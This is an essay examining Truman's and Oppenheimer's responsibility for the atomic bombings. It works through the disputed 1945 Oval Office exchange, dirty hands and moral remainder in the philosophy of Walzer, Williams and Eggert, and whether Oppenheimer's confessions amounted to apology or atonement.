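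Acheson gave the most quoted account to the *New York Times* in October 1969. He said he had accompanied Oppenheimer into Truman's office, and that Truman told him afterwards, "Don't ever bring that damn fool in here again." Truman supposedly added, "He didn't set that bomb off. I did." A cruder version, in which Truman calls Oppenheimer a "cretin", spread online in 2023 but comes from the same interview. A French author translated Acheson's words, and an English book of quotations then printed what looks like a translation back from the French.

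Acheson was probably not in the room. Truman's appointment calendar lists only Oppenheimer and Robert Patterson, who had succeeded Stimson as Secretary of War, and Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that he had gone with Patterson. Truman's memo is better evidence, because he described the meeting to Acheson as if Acheson had not been there. Black thinks that Truman complained to Acheson some months later, and that Acheson merged the two conversations over years of telling the story. If so, Truman may have made the remark about who set the bomb off, but Oppenheimer never heard it.

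As far as anyone knows, Truman didn't tell Oppenheimer "Hiroshima isn't about you" either. He says it in Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer*, and Ryan Dahn, in a Physics Today commentary, calls the scene largely accurate and says that Truman had a point. But the line is in none of the accounts that Black compares.

It is still unclear whether Oppenheimer said "I" or "we". Truman, whose testimony is the earliest, remembered him talking about his own hands. But Davis has "we", and in Lapp's version Oppenheimer said only that some atomic scientists felt they had blood on their hands. That would have been in character, since his letter about the Bikini tests attributed one of his own objections to "the concern that has been expressed" by unnamed people. Truman could easily have heard a remark about scientists in general as a personal confession. If Oppenheimer did say "we", he might have meant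 the scientists or the whole government, including Truman.

### Truman's argument

The remarks that Lilienthal and Acheson reported can be put together into an argument:

1. People died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki because someone ordered the use of the bombs.
2. Truman gave the order, and Oppenheimer did not.
3. Whoever orders the use of a weapon is responsible for the deaths that result.
4. If that person is responsible, the people who built the weapon are not.
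5. So the blood is on Truman's hands and not on Oppenheimer's.

The third premise is hard to deny, at least when someone gives the order knowingly and freely. The first is true but incomplete, since people also died because someone had built the bombs. Truman never stated the fourth premise, but he needed it, because without it he showed only that he himself had blood on his hands, which Oppenheimer had not disputed. Historians have found the second premise less certain than Truman made it sound, though it seems the safest of the four.

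### How much Truman decided

In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2025) examines what Truman knew about the plans for the bomb and concludes that he decided far less than most people suppose. General Groves described the President's role as "one of noninterference—basically, a decision not to upset the existing plans". Wellerstein goes further in *What You May Not Know About Truman*, arguing that Truman misunderstood those plans.

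Truman's first full briefing on the bomb, on 25 April 1945, lasted no more than 45 minutes. Groves had prepared a memo of more than twenty pages, and he remembered Truman interrupting to complain that he did not like to read papers. Truman made only one real intervention before Hiroshima, when he backed Stimson's wish to take Kyoto off the target list. On 25 July, the day after they last discussed it, Truman wrote in his journal that "military objectives and soldiers and sailors are the target and not women and children". Wellerstein thinks Truman meant this and believed that he and Stimson had chosen a military base over a city. On this reading, he learned otherwise only on 8 August.

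By then the Nagasaki attack was about to begin, and Truman probably did not know about it. A telegram Stimson had shown him gave dates for two plutonium bombs, the type already tested, of about 6 August and 24 August. It did not mention the untested uranium bomb that would destroy Hiroshima, so Truman could easily have expected only one attack early in the month. On 10 August he told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop. According to the diary of Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, Truman did not like the idea of killing "all those kids".

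Wellerstein admits that most scholars disagree with him about the journal. Truman might have been comforting himself, or writing for posterity. The historian Peter Kuznick notes that Hiroshima had some military importance, as Truman insisted, but the planners aimed at the civilian part of the city. Truman's description was therefore wrong whether or not he believed it.

Some of Wellerstein's case also rests on missing evidence. He told Thomas (2026), in *Alex Wellerstein on the craft of nuclear history*, that he had seen no contemporary evidence that Truman saw the final strike order. Truman could have seen it without anyone recording that he did, but historians who assume he saw it have no document showing this either. Confusion about Kyoto also explains the journal entry better than the idea that Truman lied in his own diary. Ross (2026), in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful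 Responsibility*, finds this the most original and provocative part of the book and calls it compelling.

If Wellerstein is right, Truman exaggerated when he said he had set the bomb off, and he did so on other occasions too. Seven weeks after meeting Oppenheimer, he prepared a speech for a dinner of Washington journalists in which he called the bombing "the most terrible decision a man ever had to make" and said he had made the decision at Potsdam.

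Truman was still responsible for the bombings. He had the authority to stop them, as he showed on 10 August, and he could have asked what sort of place Hiroshima was. But his ignorance matters to anyone who uses his order as an excuse. Subordinates usually defer to a leader because they assume he knows the facts and has weighed them. Truman could hardly have weighed the deaths of Hiroshima's civilians if he thought the target was a base. Oppenheimer had met with the Interim Committee, which wanted a target surrounded by workers' homes, so he may well have known more about the intended victims than the President did. But he had no way of knowing how badly Truman had misunderstood.

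### Whether the order clears the builder

Dahn's commentary offers the best case for the fourth premise. When people argue about the firebombing of Dresden, Hamburg or Tokyo, they blame the generals and politicians who approved it, not the inventors of the firebomb. Machine guns and assault rifles have killed millions more people in combat than atomic bombs, and their inventors mostly escape blame too.

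This is a fair description of how people assign blame, but they may be assigning it badly. The comparison with guns is also loose, because someone who invents a rifle usually cannot know who will fire it decades later, or at whom. Oppenheimer's laboratory made a handful of bombs for one government in one war, and Dahn himself says there was never any question that the military would use the bomb once it was ready. Another person's free choice often reduces the supplier's responsibility. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife is not to blame for a stabbing he had no reason to expect, but he would be much more to blame if the customer had told him what the knife was for.

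Dahn also mentions an exception to his rule. People do remember and blame Fritz Haber, the chemist who developed poison gas for Germany in the First World War. Dahn thinks the public believes scientists are especially upright, and so is shocked when they make something horrible. That may explain why Haber is famous, but it does not show that people are wrong to blame him.

Truman's argument is also one answer to the wider problem of many hands, a phrase associated with the political theorist Dennis Thompson. The problem is that responsibility is hard to assign when many people contributed to one outcome. Everyone involved in the bombings could point to someone else. Groves could say that the President had let the plans go ahead, and Truman could say that he had left the targets to the War Department. The Scientific Panel disclaimed any special competence in politics, and Oppenheimer later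 said that the use of the bomb had never been the scientists' decision. Each of these statements is more or less true, but if we accept them all, nobody is responsible for killing more than 100,000 people.

Truman gave all the responsibility to the person at the top. He kept a sign on his desk that read "The buck stops here." This is a sensible rule for public accountability, because voters and Congress need someone who cannot pass the blame down, but it does not clear everyone below. The head of an airline may rightly resign after a crash, but her resignation does not make the mechanic who skipped an inspection any less to blame.

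The opposite solution is to divide responsibility among everyone who took part, so that each person bears a small share. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued against this, and a small example shows the problem.

Suppose Ann is the only person who can build a certain bomb, and Ben is the only person who can order its use. Ann builds it, Ben gives the order, and 100 people die. Either of them could have saved all 100 by refusing.

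All 100 people died because of what both Ann and Ben did. Splitting the responsibility equally would assign 50 deaths to each of them, but no 50 people died because of Ann alone. Truman's version would assign all 100 deaths to Ben and none to Ann, as if everyone would have died even if she had refused to build the bomb.

Ann and Ben can each be held responsible for 100 deaths even though only 100 people died. Each could have saved the same 100 people by refusing, so the two figures should not be added. If they together owe someone £100 and Ben pays it all, Ann no longer owes that person anything. But Ben cannot remove Ann's responsibility for a killing by accepting his own. When Truman told Oppenheimer to let him worry about the blood, he was treating guilt as a debt that he could pay for both of them.

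People can also choose badly if they count only their share of the deaths. Suppose Ann's fee for building the bomb would let her save 60 other people, whom nobody else can help. If she counts only her share, she will weigh 50 deaths against 60 lives saved and conclude that she should take the job. But she ought to refuse, because 100 people will die if she builds the bomb and 60 if she doesn't.

The error grows with the number of people involved. If 98 more people were each necessary to the bombing, each person's equal share would drop to one death, even though any one of the hundred could still have saved everyone by refusing. A person planning a massacre could make his share as small as he liked by recruiting extra accomplices and arranging the plan so that each one was necessary.

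How much blame Ann and Ben each deserve depends on what they knew and intended, how free they were to refuse, and how good their reasons were, so the example does not show that they deserve the same blame. If Ben had lied to Ann about the target, she would be much less to blame. If the bombing was justified, perhaps neither is to blame, but Ann would then be blameless because the bombing was justified, not because Ben gave the order.

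Oppenheimer also differs from Ann because he may not have been necessary. Bethe thought Los Alamos might have succeeded under another director, but more slowly. In that case, Oppenheimer's refusal could have saved lives only by delaying the bomb. It might have saved very many people or none, depending on how soon Japan would have surrendered without the bombs, which historians still dispute.

But being replaceable is not a complete excuse. Suppose a second builder, Carol, would have taken over at once if Ann had refused, and Ann would have done the same for Carol. Then neither woman could have saved anyone by refusing alone. If that cleared each of them, two willing builders would be less responsible for the bomb than one, which is absurd. They have to consider what they made possible together as well as the difference each made alone. So Oppenheimer could share responsibility for the bomb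 with its other makers even if someone else could have done his job, though we can't calculate how much blame he deserves this way.

Truman was therefore right that he had blood on his hands, but wrong to think that this left Oppenheimer's clean.

### Guilt as a way of claiming credit

Truman may have had another reason to be annoyed. Black suggests that by taking on the guilt for the bomb, Oppenheimer was also taking credit for it, and that Truman wanted the credit himself because he believed the bomb had saved American lives. This is a guess about Truman's feelings, but it fits the remark Acheson reported, "He didn't set that bomb off. I did," which sounds at least partly like Truman defending his claim to the credit.

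The best-known version of the charge comes from John von Neumann, a mathematician who also worked at Los Alamos. The sociologist Charles Thorpe (2023), in *The author of ‘Oppenheimer...’*, quotes him as saying, "Some people profess guilt to claim credit for the sin." Thorpe does not give a source, so the exact words and the occasion are uncertain. He uses the quotation in a passage about Oppenheimer, but the remark does not name him.

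Von Neumann could plausibly have said it. His friend Stanislaw Ulam, another Los Alamos mathematician, told the biographer Martin Sherwin, in *Stanislaus Ulam's Interview*, that von Neumann "didn't especially like Oppenheimer". But Ulam also called von Neumann's testimony at the 1954 security hearing objective and correct. If the jibe is genuine, it came from someone who could still be fair to Oppenheimer.

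Some evidence supports the charge. Thorpe thinks Oppenheimer sometimes seemed to encourage the idea that the bomb was his personal creation and responsibility, when it was the product of an enormous scientific, industrial and military operation. Barton Bernstein (2007) writes in *Of Martians, aerodynamics, and fathering the bomb* that Oppenheimer often claimed not to want to be known as the father of the atomic bomb, but that after Hiroshima he was also frequently proud of his major role in creating it.

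Pride and guilt can both be sincere, though, and here they depend on the same fact, that Oppenheimer helped to build the bomb. Any honest confession had to include his role as director of Los Alamos, which was bound to sound important. Even if he enjoyed that importance, he could still have been guilty and felt guilty.

The charge is more serious when the person exaggerates their part. Oppenheimer claimed too much if he said "I have blood on my hands" and meant that the bomb was mainly his doing, but not if he said "we" or meant only that he was one of those responsible. The same criticism applies to Truman, who spoke of a decision he had made at Potsdam when, according to Wellerstein, he had mostly let other people's plans go ahead.

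A confession is also less likely to be a bid for credit if it includes things nobody would boast about. Blood on one's hands is a grand image that suits a tragic hero. Four months before he met Truman, Oppenheimer had signed the panel's report in favour of direct military use, but he does not mention it in any surviving account of the meeting.

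## Moral remainder: guilt after a choice that may have been right

Oppenheimer could share responsibility for the bomb without having done wrong by building it. If the bomb was the least bad way to end the war, he may have done what he should have. Some philosophers think he would still have had something to answer for, and they call this a moral remainder. Others think someone who did the right thing has nothing to be guilty of, however bad he feels.

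### What is left over

Suppose a man takes his neighbour's car without asking because a child is bleeding badly and he has no other way to reach the hospital. On the way out he scrapes the car on a gatepost. He did the right thing, but he still owes his neighbour an explanation and the cost of the repair, and she would have reason to be annoyed if he dismissed the damage.

A choice leaves a moral remainder when three conditions hold:

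1. The person had a duty to someone, such as a duty not to take her car.
2. Something more important justified breaking that duty.
3. The duty kept some of its force all the same, so the person still owes something to whoever they wronged, or ought to feel something about it that a bystander need not feel.

People disagree mostly about whether the duty keeps any force. In *Dirty Hands Defended*, the philosopher Linda Eggert (2023) argues that it does. In her example, someone turns a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it kills one. Eggert accepts that this is permissible. But the reason for turning the trolley is to save the five, which has nothing to do with the one man's right not to be killed. His right therefore still stands, and whoever turned the trolley may have a duty to apologise and make some effort to address the wrong.

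An opponent can reply that the neighbour only had a right that nobody take her car without a good enough reason. The man had one, so on this view he broke no duty to her. Eggert objects that rights are supposed to help us decide what we may do, but here we could only find out what rights people have after we had decided. The opponent also has to explain why the man should pay for the scrape, and could say that it would be unfair to leave the neighbour with the cost of a rescue. That explanation works reasonably well for a car, but not for the man on the track, since nobody can bear his loss for him.

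What someone owes can also differ from what they should feel. In *Political Action*, the American political theorist Michael Walzer (1973) mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick's suggestion that breaking a moral rule for good reasons may leave a "duty to make reparations", which Nozick did not call guilt. The man with the car could pay the whole bill and feel nothing. Oppenheimer was closer to the opposite case, since he felt a good deal but many of the people he might have owed something were dead.

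### Guilt, shame and the three drivers

People who cause harm can feel several other things that are easily confused with a moral remainder. We feel plain guilt when we believe we did something wrong, usually without thinking we had to do it. Shame is about what sort of person we are or how we look to others, and it can occur without a victim. Someone can be ashamed of a cowardly thought they never acted on.

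Talk of dirty hands also draws partly on the old religious idea of being unclean. In the fourth century, Bishop Basil the Great distinguished killing in war from murder, but said that soldiers who had killed should perhaps stay away from communion for three years because their hands were unclean. Walzer, who quotes him, thinks this impurity is closely related to guilt but not the same. Oppenheimer's image of blood on his hands could suggest either impurity or guilt.

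Bernard Williams illustrated agent-regret with a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. *The Problem of Dirty Hands in Democracies* (Nick, 2019) explains the idea by comparing three drivers. The first sees another car hit a child and regrets it as any witness would. The second is driving carefully when a child runs out too close for her to stop. She did nothing wrong, but she feels agent-regret because, unlike the witness, she killed the child. The third falls asleep at the wheel and kills a child. She is at fault and should feel remorse.

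Friends will try to talk the careful driver out of her feelings. Williams thought they were right to, but he pointed out that they comfort her rather than the witness because they recognise her special relation to the death. She has no moral remainder in the strict sense, though, because she broke no duty.

None of these drivers meant to hit anyone. The ship's captain deliberately seals a flooding compartment with sailors inside, knowing that they will drown, and he has a compelling reason. The philosopher Stephen de Wijze, whom Nick follows, argues that regret is too weak for someone in this position, because he seriously wronged other people. Agent-regret is also too weak, because he did more than play an unlucky part in events. Remorse would falsely suggest that he had no justification. De Wijze calls the fitting response tragic-remorse, which is what someone should feel after doing wrong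 for compelling moral reasons. If the captain's choice left a moral remainder, he should feel tragic-remorse about it, and he may also owe the sailors' families something.

### The formal puzzle

Many critics think that all this is simply contradictory. The captain ought to get the sailors out of the compartment (call this A). He also ought to keep the ship from sinking (B). He cannot do both. If we add two principles that most people accept, we can derive a contradiction:

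1. The captain ought to do A.
2. The captain ought to do B.
3. He cannot do both A and B.
4. If he ought to do A and he ought to do B, then he ought to do both. Philosophers call this rule agglomeration.
5. So he ought to do both A and B.
6. If he ought to do something, then he can do it. This is the principle that "ought implies can".
7. He cannot do both, so it is not true that he ought to do both.

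Lines 5 and 7 contradict each other. The assumptions imply both O(A and B) and not-O(A and B), where O means "ought", so at least one assumption must be false.

The simplest response is to deny that the captain really had both duties. According to Walzer, the philosophers Richard Brandt and R. M. Hare argued roughly this in a debate about the rules of war. Brandt thought that careful enough calculation would always show either that one course was right or that the choice did not matter. Hare thought that the principles we learn as children can conflict, but that a higher level of moral thinking resolves the conflict. If they are right, the captain's only real duty was to save the ship, and his choice leaves no moral remainder.

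Williams's "Ethical Consistency" gives up agglomeration instead. The captain could save the sailors or save the ship, so he could meet either duty alone. It does not follow that he has a further duty to do both, which is impossible. Other kinds of reasons do not always combine either. It may be sensible to accept a job in Leeds and sensible to accept one in Lisbon, but not sensible to accept both.

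Without agglomeration, both duties can be real. The captain can decide that the ship comes first without cancelling his duty to the sailors, and his anguish afterwards can be a response to that duty rather than confusion. Still, Williams's rejection of agglomeration shows only that a moral remainder is possible, not that the duty to the sailors survives, which Brandt could still deny. It also has a drawback, because oughts usually do combine. If you ought to feed the dog and ought to post a letter, you ought to do both.

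Another version of the puzzle does not need agglomeration. The captain ought to seal the compartment because he has to in order to save the ship, but he also has a duty to the sailors not to seal it. The same act then seems to be both right and wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, believers in dirty hands claim exactly this, and they mean the whole act rather than different aspects of it. Eggert makes a more modest claim that is easier to defend. She thinks an act can be permissible all things considered and still wrong somebody. This is no more contradictory than saying that a medicine is worth taking and will make you sick.

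### Walzer's politician

Most modern writing on dirty hands starts from Walzer's article. He took the phrase from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a Communist leader named Hoederer says his hands are dirty up to the elbows and asks, "Do you think you can govern innocently?" Walzer agreed with Hoederer that it isn't possible.

Walzer gives two examples. In the first, a decent candidate can win an important election only by promising school-building contracts to a dishonest local party boss. In the second, a newly elected leader who has always called torture abominable has to decide whether to order the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where bombs are set to go off around the city. Walzer thinks both men might be right to go ahead, and that both would be guilty of something if they did. He even wants this candidate, rather than someone with no scruples, to make the deal, because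 this one knows it is wrong.

Walzer thinks the politician who orders the torture should do more than feel terrible. St Augustine's melancholy soldier felt sad about killing in a just war, but Augustine did not think the soldier had done wrong. Walzer's politician believes he has committed a crime, and Walzer agrees, writing that "it is by his dirty hands that we know him". Walzer thinks he should admit his guilt and perhaps do penance.

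He finds support in the way people defend themselves when they break a moral rule. They typically deny being at fault when they offer a justification and admit it when they offer an excuse. Hamlet does both at once when he tells his mother, "I must be cruel only to be kind." He expects his cruelty to lead to kindness, but he does not deny being cruel.

The article gives little help in deciding whether a particular wrong was necessary, because Walzer assumes the necessity in his examples. He asks us to accept, for instance, that the candidate ought to win the election. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later set a much higher standard, under which leaders could justifiably dirty their hands only in a "supreme emergency", when the survival of their community was at stake. He thought Britain met this standard early in the war, when it bombed German cities and a Nazi victory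 seemed likely. But he held that the atomic attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not meet it and were simply immoral.

Anyone who describes Oppenheimer as having dirty hands in Walzer's sense has to either disagree with Walzer about the bombings or apply the description only to building the bomb, not to using it.

### Whether feeling guilty proves anything

Hare had another explanation of why good people feel guilty after breaking a moral rule for good reasons. As Walzer presents it, most people should follow rules such as the one against killing, because they would make too many mistakes if they calculated afresh every time. Anyone with this habit will feel guilty even on the rare occasions when breaking the rule is right. If he did not, Hare wrote, "he would not be such a good man." On this view, his guilt is only a sign of a useful habit, not evidence that he did wrong.

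Walzer replied that people told their guilt is merely useful will either reject this explanation or accept it and tend to stop feeling guilty, except perhaps for a kind of superstitious anxiety. He also disliked the idea of encouraging guilt in people who, according to Hare, are innocent, because guilt is painful and we should be helping them escape it.

This reply shows that Hare's theory might work badly if everyone believed it, but a theory can be true even if believing it has bad effects. If a psychologist's explanation of the fear of spiders cured some people of that fear, we would not conclude that spiders are dangerous.

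The British philosopher Philippa Foot pointed out in her 1983 article "Moral Realism and Moral Dilemma" that feeling guilty does not prove that one is guilty. For example, people often feel guilty for surviving an accident that killed their friends, though they did nothing wrong. Eggert agrees that our emotions can be mistaken. She bases her defence of moral remainders on the victims' rights rather than on emotions, and those rights exist whatever the person who caused the harm feels.

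According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kai Nielsen thought there was no moral remainder. He held that when all the options are bad, we should choose the lesser evil, and that someone who does so has not done wrong. She will probably feel guilty without being guilty. Nielsen called the idea of dirty hands a conceptual confusion.

Nick challenges this view with an example. A criminal is holding a woman and two other hostages, and will kill all three unless she kills one of the others. She picks one, kills him, walks free with the third, and hardly thinks about it again. This is disturbing even if she made the right choice. Nielsen could agree, because someone so unmoved might be too quick to kill next time. But that worry is about the woman's character and leaves out the man she killed. If his sister asked what had happened, the woman would surely owe her more than the observation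 that killing him was the lesser evil.

The obligations she would have are a better reason to believe in moral remainders than her feelings are. They do not refute Nielsen, who could say that the sister deserves kindness and the truth, but not an admission of guilt. Whether kindness and the truth are enough depends on whether the dead man still had a claim not to be killed, and on that question Eggert's position seems more plausible.

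Another of Walzer's cases helps distinguish guilt from merely feeling guilty. Some members of a firing squad receive rifles loaded with blanks, so that no soldier knows whether he is a killer. If the execution is just, the blanks spare soldiers who have done nothing wrong some pain, and we should be glad of that. But if a soldier believes the prisoner is innocent, takes part anyway for some overriding reason, and is comforted by the blanks, he was never serious about his belief.

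Oppenheimer had such consolations, since other people had decided to use the bomb and somebody else might have directed Los Alamos. But in 1965 he still did not think his conscience should be entirely easy. This makes him look more like the soldier who believes something is wrong than the one who needs only to forget his part, though it does not show that his belief was true.

### Whether a good leader has to suffer

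In *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, the political theorist Demetris Tillyris (2019) thinks politicians should acknowledge what is morally bad about their choices but need not be in anguish over them. He rejects the usual expectation among writers on dirty hands that a good leader will suffer for what he has done, which he calls the "no pain, no gain" hypothesis. Sartre's character Hoederer chose politics knowing what it involved, and is calm about his dirty hands, even proud of them. On Tillyris's account, Winston Churchill did not agonise over bombing German cities or repent of it.

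Tillyris thinks philosophers have reasoned in a circle. They think inner conflict is painful because it is a sort of malfunction, and they think it is a malfunction because they find it painful. Experienced politicians may find inner conflict normal, or even exciting.

Tillyris is right that suffering is a poor measure of a leader, because people can suffer a great deal without making amends, or make amends while feeling little. But outsiders can't easily tell calm acknowledgement from indifference, as with Churchill. Tillyris says Churchill understood the moral harm, but also quotes Alex Bellamy, who has written on the ethics of terror-bombing, as finding no indication that Churchill had moral concerns about it when the campaign began. If Bellamy is right, Churchill may have been calm because he did not recognize the moral harm.

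If Tillyris is right, Truman's dislike of killing "all those kids" is better evidence about his conscience than whether he lost sleep, and Oppenheimer's anguish does not by itself make him a better man than Truman.

### Four verdicts on Oppenheimer

Whether Oppenheimer's guilt was a moral remainder depends on whether his actions were justified. The table lists four possible verdicts and what would have to be true for each.

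| Verdict | Necessity | Alternatives | What he knew after Germany's surrender |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Justified without remainder** | The bomb prevented a much greater loss of life, and this left its victims with no claim against its makers. | Refusing, resigning or giving different advice would have been worse. | He had good reason to think that Japan would fight on until an invasion. |
| **Justified with remainder** | The bomb prevented a much greater loss of life, but its victims kept their claim not to be killed. | Refusing, resigning or giving different advice would have been worse. | He had good reason to expect an invasion, and he knew that civilians would die. |
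| **Wrong** | The war could have ended without the bomb, or without a surprise attack on a city. | He could have taken a better course, such as pressing for an explicit warning. | He knew, or should have known, that the fear of a German bomb no longer justified the work and that he had a better course. |
| **Causally involved without fault** | It does not matter whether the bomb was necessary. | He had no real control over whether the bomb was made or used. | He did not know, and could not reasonably have known, what his work was for. |

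Oppenheimer's involvement was more than causal. He knew Los Alamos was making a bomb, and he had sat with the committee that recommended using it. Williams's lorry driver is a better model for a technician elsewhere in the Manhattan Project who didn't know what the work was for because of the secrecy rules.

The two "justified" verdicts rest on almost the same facts about the war. They differ over whether the victims kept their right not to be killed, which no document from 1945 could settle. Many of the dead at Hiroshima, such as the children, were not threatening anyone. If Eggert is right about the man on the track, they kept that right even if killing them saved many more lives, so it is hard to defend the verdict that the bombings were justified and left no remainder.

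An absolutist, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's term, thinks that deliberately killing innocent people is always wrong, and so can condemn the bombings without knowing anything about Japan's plans. Everyone else has to look at the historical evidence to decide between "justified" and "wrong", and may reach different verdicts on different things Oppenheimer did.

His case is strongest for starting work on the bomb, when the scientists feared that Hitler would get one first. For the period after Germany's surrender, his justification was the prospect of an invasion of Japan. To judge it, we would need to know what he had heard by summer 1945 about the invasion plans and Japan's willingness to surrender. If he did learn of the Japanese approach to Moscow only much later, the bombings could have been unnecessary without his being to blame for failing to see that.

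Oppenheimer's advice is the hardest part to justify. He later said that the warning to Japan was inadequate even by what people knew in 1945. If so, he could have recommended a better one, and his advice on this was probably wrong. In that case, he ought to have felt ordinary guilt about it rather than tragic-remorse.

We should also be suspicious of claims that a terrible act was necessary. In *Seductions of Power*, the political theorist Edward Hall (2026) points out that politicians often make such claims falsely, and that people who want credit for a great good are likely to be poor judges in their own case. The same applies to AI developers who say that a less careful rival would otherwise build the technology first. By 1945 Oppenheimer had worked on the bomb for more than two years and hoped that it would end war, so he was badly placed to decide whether the work should stop.

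Hall adds that citizens seldom have enough information to judge such claims afterwards. This is less of a problem for 1945 than for recent decisions, because historians can now read many of the secret papers. But no archive can show for certain what Japan would have done without the bombs.

Walzer discusses a view he finds in the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, that someone who does a terrible thing for a good end is justified if, and only if, that end comes about. A defender of Oppenheimer might use this view to argue that the bomb was justified because nobody used a nuclear weapon in war in the decades after 1945. Walzer answers that outcomes have many causes, some accidental, and that "history has no powers of absolution".

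Oppenheimer's guilt does not show that his choice was justified, because he could have felt much the same whether his anguish was tragic-remorse for a justified wrong, plain guilt for an unjustified one, agent-regret for something that was not his fault, or simply a mistake. Walzer wrote that a politician's willingness to bear his guilt is the only evidence he can offer us, but he meant evidence that the politician is good enough for politics. In his example, Walzer had already assumed that ordering the torture was the right choice.

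The writer Ariel Dorfman, in a passage Hall quotes, observes that real torturers tend to think of themselves as patriots who endure a few sleepless nights for the common good. Their sleepless nights do not make the torture necessary. Anyone who calls Oppenheimer's guilt a moral remainder is claiming that he was justified, and has to defend that claim with evidence about Germany, Japan and what else he could have done.

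## Whether a public confession discharges anything

Oppenheimer spoke in public about the sin of physicists, told a president about blood on his hands, and seems to have wept in front of survivors. To discharge an obligation is to meet it or cancel it, so that it no longer binds. Whether his words discharged anything depends on the obligation, because someone who helped to cause more than 100,000 deaths could have several. His words might bear on:

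- his duty to tell the truth about what he did
- his debt to the victims
- the blame he deserves
- his duty to prevent more harm
- his own distress

Distress isn't an obligation, but people often confess to get rid of it, and they can easily mistake feeling better for having paid.

A public confession can largely meet the duty to tell the truth if it is specific enough. It can also meet a small part of what is owed to the victims if it reaches them. By itself, it does very little to lessen blame or prevent further harm.

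### What a full apology contains

The philosopher Nick Smith (2013), in *Just Apologies*, sets a demanding standard that he calls a categorical apology. It has twelve conditions, which in shortened form are:

1. The offender and the victim agree on a detailed record of what happened, including what the offender intended.
2. The offender accepts blame for the harm, rather than expressing sympathy or calling it an accident.
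3. She is responsible for the harm herself and is not standing in for someone else.
4. She names each harm, and does not apologise only for a lesser one.
5. She says which moral principle each harm violated.
6. She commits herself to those principles and accepts that the victim is right to be offended.
7. She treats the victim as someone she has to answer to.
8. She believes she made a mistake and wishes she could undo it.
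9. She delivers the apology to the victim.
10. She does not reoffend, and she makes up for the harm as well as she can.
11. She apologises for the victim's sake and to affirm the value she violated, not purely for her own benefit.
12. She feels a fitting amount of guilt and sorrow, and sympathy for the victim.

Smith uses this list as an ideal for judging apologies, and he thinks those that fall short can still have worth. Few real apologies would meet it. In *Justice Through Apologies*, a review of his later book, Colleen Murphy says he reduces the list to four demands. The person apologising must give a detailed account, accept the appropriate blame, provide compensation, and not do it again. Smith applied his standard to Eliot Spitzer, the governor of New York who apologised in 2008 after reports that he had used an escort service. Spitzer fell short partly because he did not specify the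 harms he had caused.

The second condition rules out much of what people call apologising. We can say we are sorry that somebody's grandmother has died without accepting blame for her death. Smith quotes a partner in a large American law firm who advises that "'I'm sorry' is not the same as 'I'm at fault.'" The partner is right, which is why Smith thinks "I was wrong" makes a better apology. The interpreter remembered Oppenheimer saying again and again in 1964 how sorry he was, but those words alone don't establish whether he was admitting fault.

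The word "apology" used to mean a defense rather than an admission of wrongdoing. In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates argues his case in court and admits nothing. Smith dates the modern sense to around the sixteenth century. Oppenheimer's 1965 television interview, in which he explained why the wartime leaders had expected an invasion, was closer to an apology in the old sense.

### Apologising for something you would do again

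The eighth condition makes a full apology difficult for anyone who did a justified wrong. The ship's captain who sealed the flooding compartment does not think he made a mistake and would seal it again, so by Smith's standard he can never fully apologise to the sailors' families. By the same standard, Oppenheimer could not fully apologise for building the bomb while he declined to regret its technical success.

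In *Official apologies as reparations for dirty hands*, the philosopher Christina Nick (2022) argues that people like the captain can apologise sincerely. She starts with an ordinary case in which a reckless cyclist crashes into her, spills her coffee, says it was entirely his fault, and then adds that he would do the same again. We would not believe he was sorry, because we normally treat a refusal to change as evidence that the remorse is fake.

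Nick thinks this inference fails when someone had to choose between two evils. The captain can be horrified at what he did to the sailors and still believe that letting the ship sink would have been worse. Nick calls this "remorse without repudiation", a phrase she borrows from the philosophers D. Z. Phillips and H. S. Price. The captain cannot promise never to do it again, but he can explain what forced him to choose, which gives the families some reason to believe that he values sailors' lives.

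Someone might object that the captain should offer sympathy and compensation instead, and leave apologies to people who acted wrongly. Nick answers that sympathy is too weak if he really wronged the sailors. Her answer works only for people who already believe in moral remainders, since a critic who thinks the captain wronged nobody will think sympathy is enough. But in everyday life we seem to apologise for justified acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Atonement* give the example of missing a coffee date because of a family emergency. You did nothing wrong, but you broke a promise, so you might explain yourself, offer something like an apology, and make it up to your friend.

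The captain can therefore offer the families most of a full apology, but he cannot tell them that he wishes he had acted differently, which some of them may want to hear most.

Oppenheimer needs this defence only for what he thought was justified. He told Cahn in 1960 that the warning to Japan was inadequate, even given what people knew in 1945. For his own part in that failure, he could have apologised in the ordinary way and said he should have given different advice.

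### What atonement adds

Atonement usually takes more than an apology. In a video from Biola University, the British philosopher Richard Swinburne says a wrongdoer should repent, apologise, make reparation, and perhaps do something further, which he calls penance. For example, someone who owes a watch should ideally give a bit more than the watch because of the trouble he has caused. Swinburne thinks giving this extra amount makes the apology sincere.

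Not every wrong requires all four parts of atonement: repentance, apology, reparation and penance. In *Responsibility, Atonement, and Forgiveness* (2013), Swinburne writes that some apology is always required, and that repentance is also required if the wrong was "subjective", meaning roughly that the wrongdoer believed at the time that he was doing wrong. The victim can decide how much reparation to ask for, if any. Swinburne also allows someone else to provide the reparation that the wrongdoer offers. A government could pay sums that no physicist could afford, but the physicist would still have to apologise himself.

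Nick reports that Stephen de Wijze, who coined the term "tragic-remorse", lists the same four elements for politicians with dirty hands. A public confession contains at most two of them, repentance and apology. On Swinburne's account, it could be enough only if the victims chose to excuse the wrongdoer from the rest.

### Who can give an apology and who can accept one

The choice to forgive belongs to the victims, and those most wronged by the bombings were dead. Survivors could forgive Oppenheimer for what the bombs had done to them. A mother could forgive him for the loss of her child, but she could not forgive him on the child's behalf. If only the person killed can forgive a killing, some of the killer's obligation remains whatever he does.

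Nobody who heard Oppenheimer's best-known confessions could forgive him. Neither Truman nor the audience at MIT were victims, so Truman had no standing to tell him to stop worrying about the blood on his hands, and the audience had none to absolve him. In 1960 the Reynolds family, Americans living in Hiroshima, wrote to him that people there bore no animosity towards any individual. This was kind and may have been true, but the family could not forgive him on the city's behalf.

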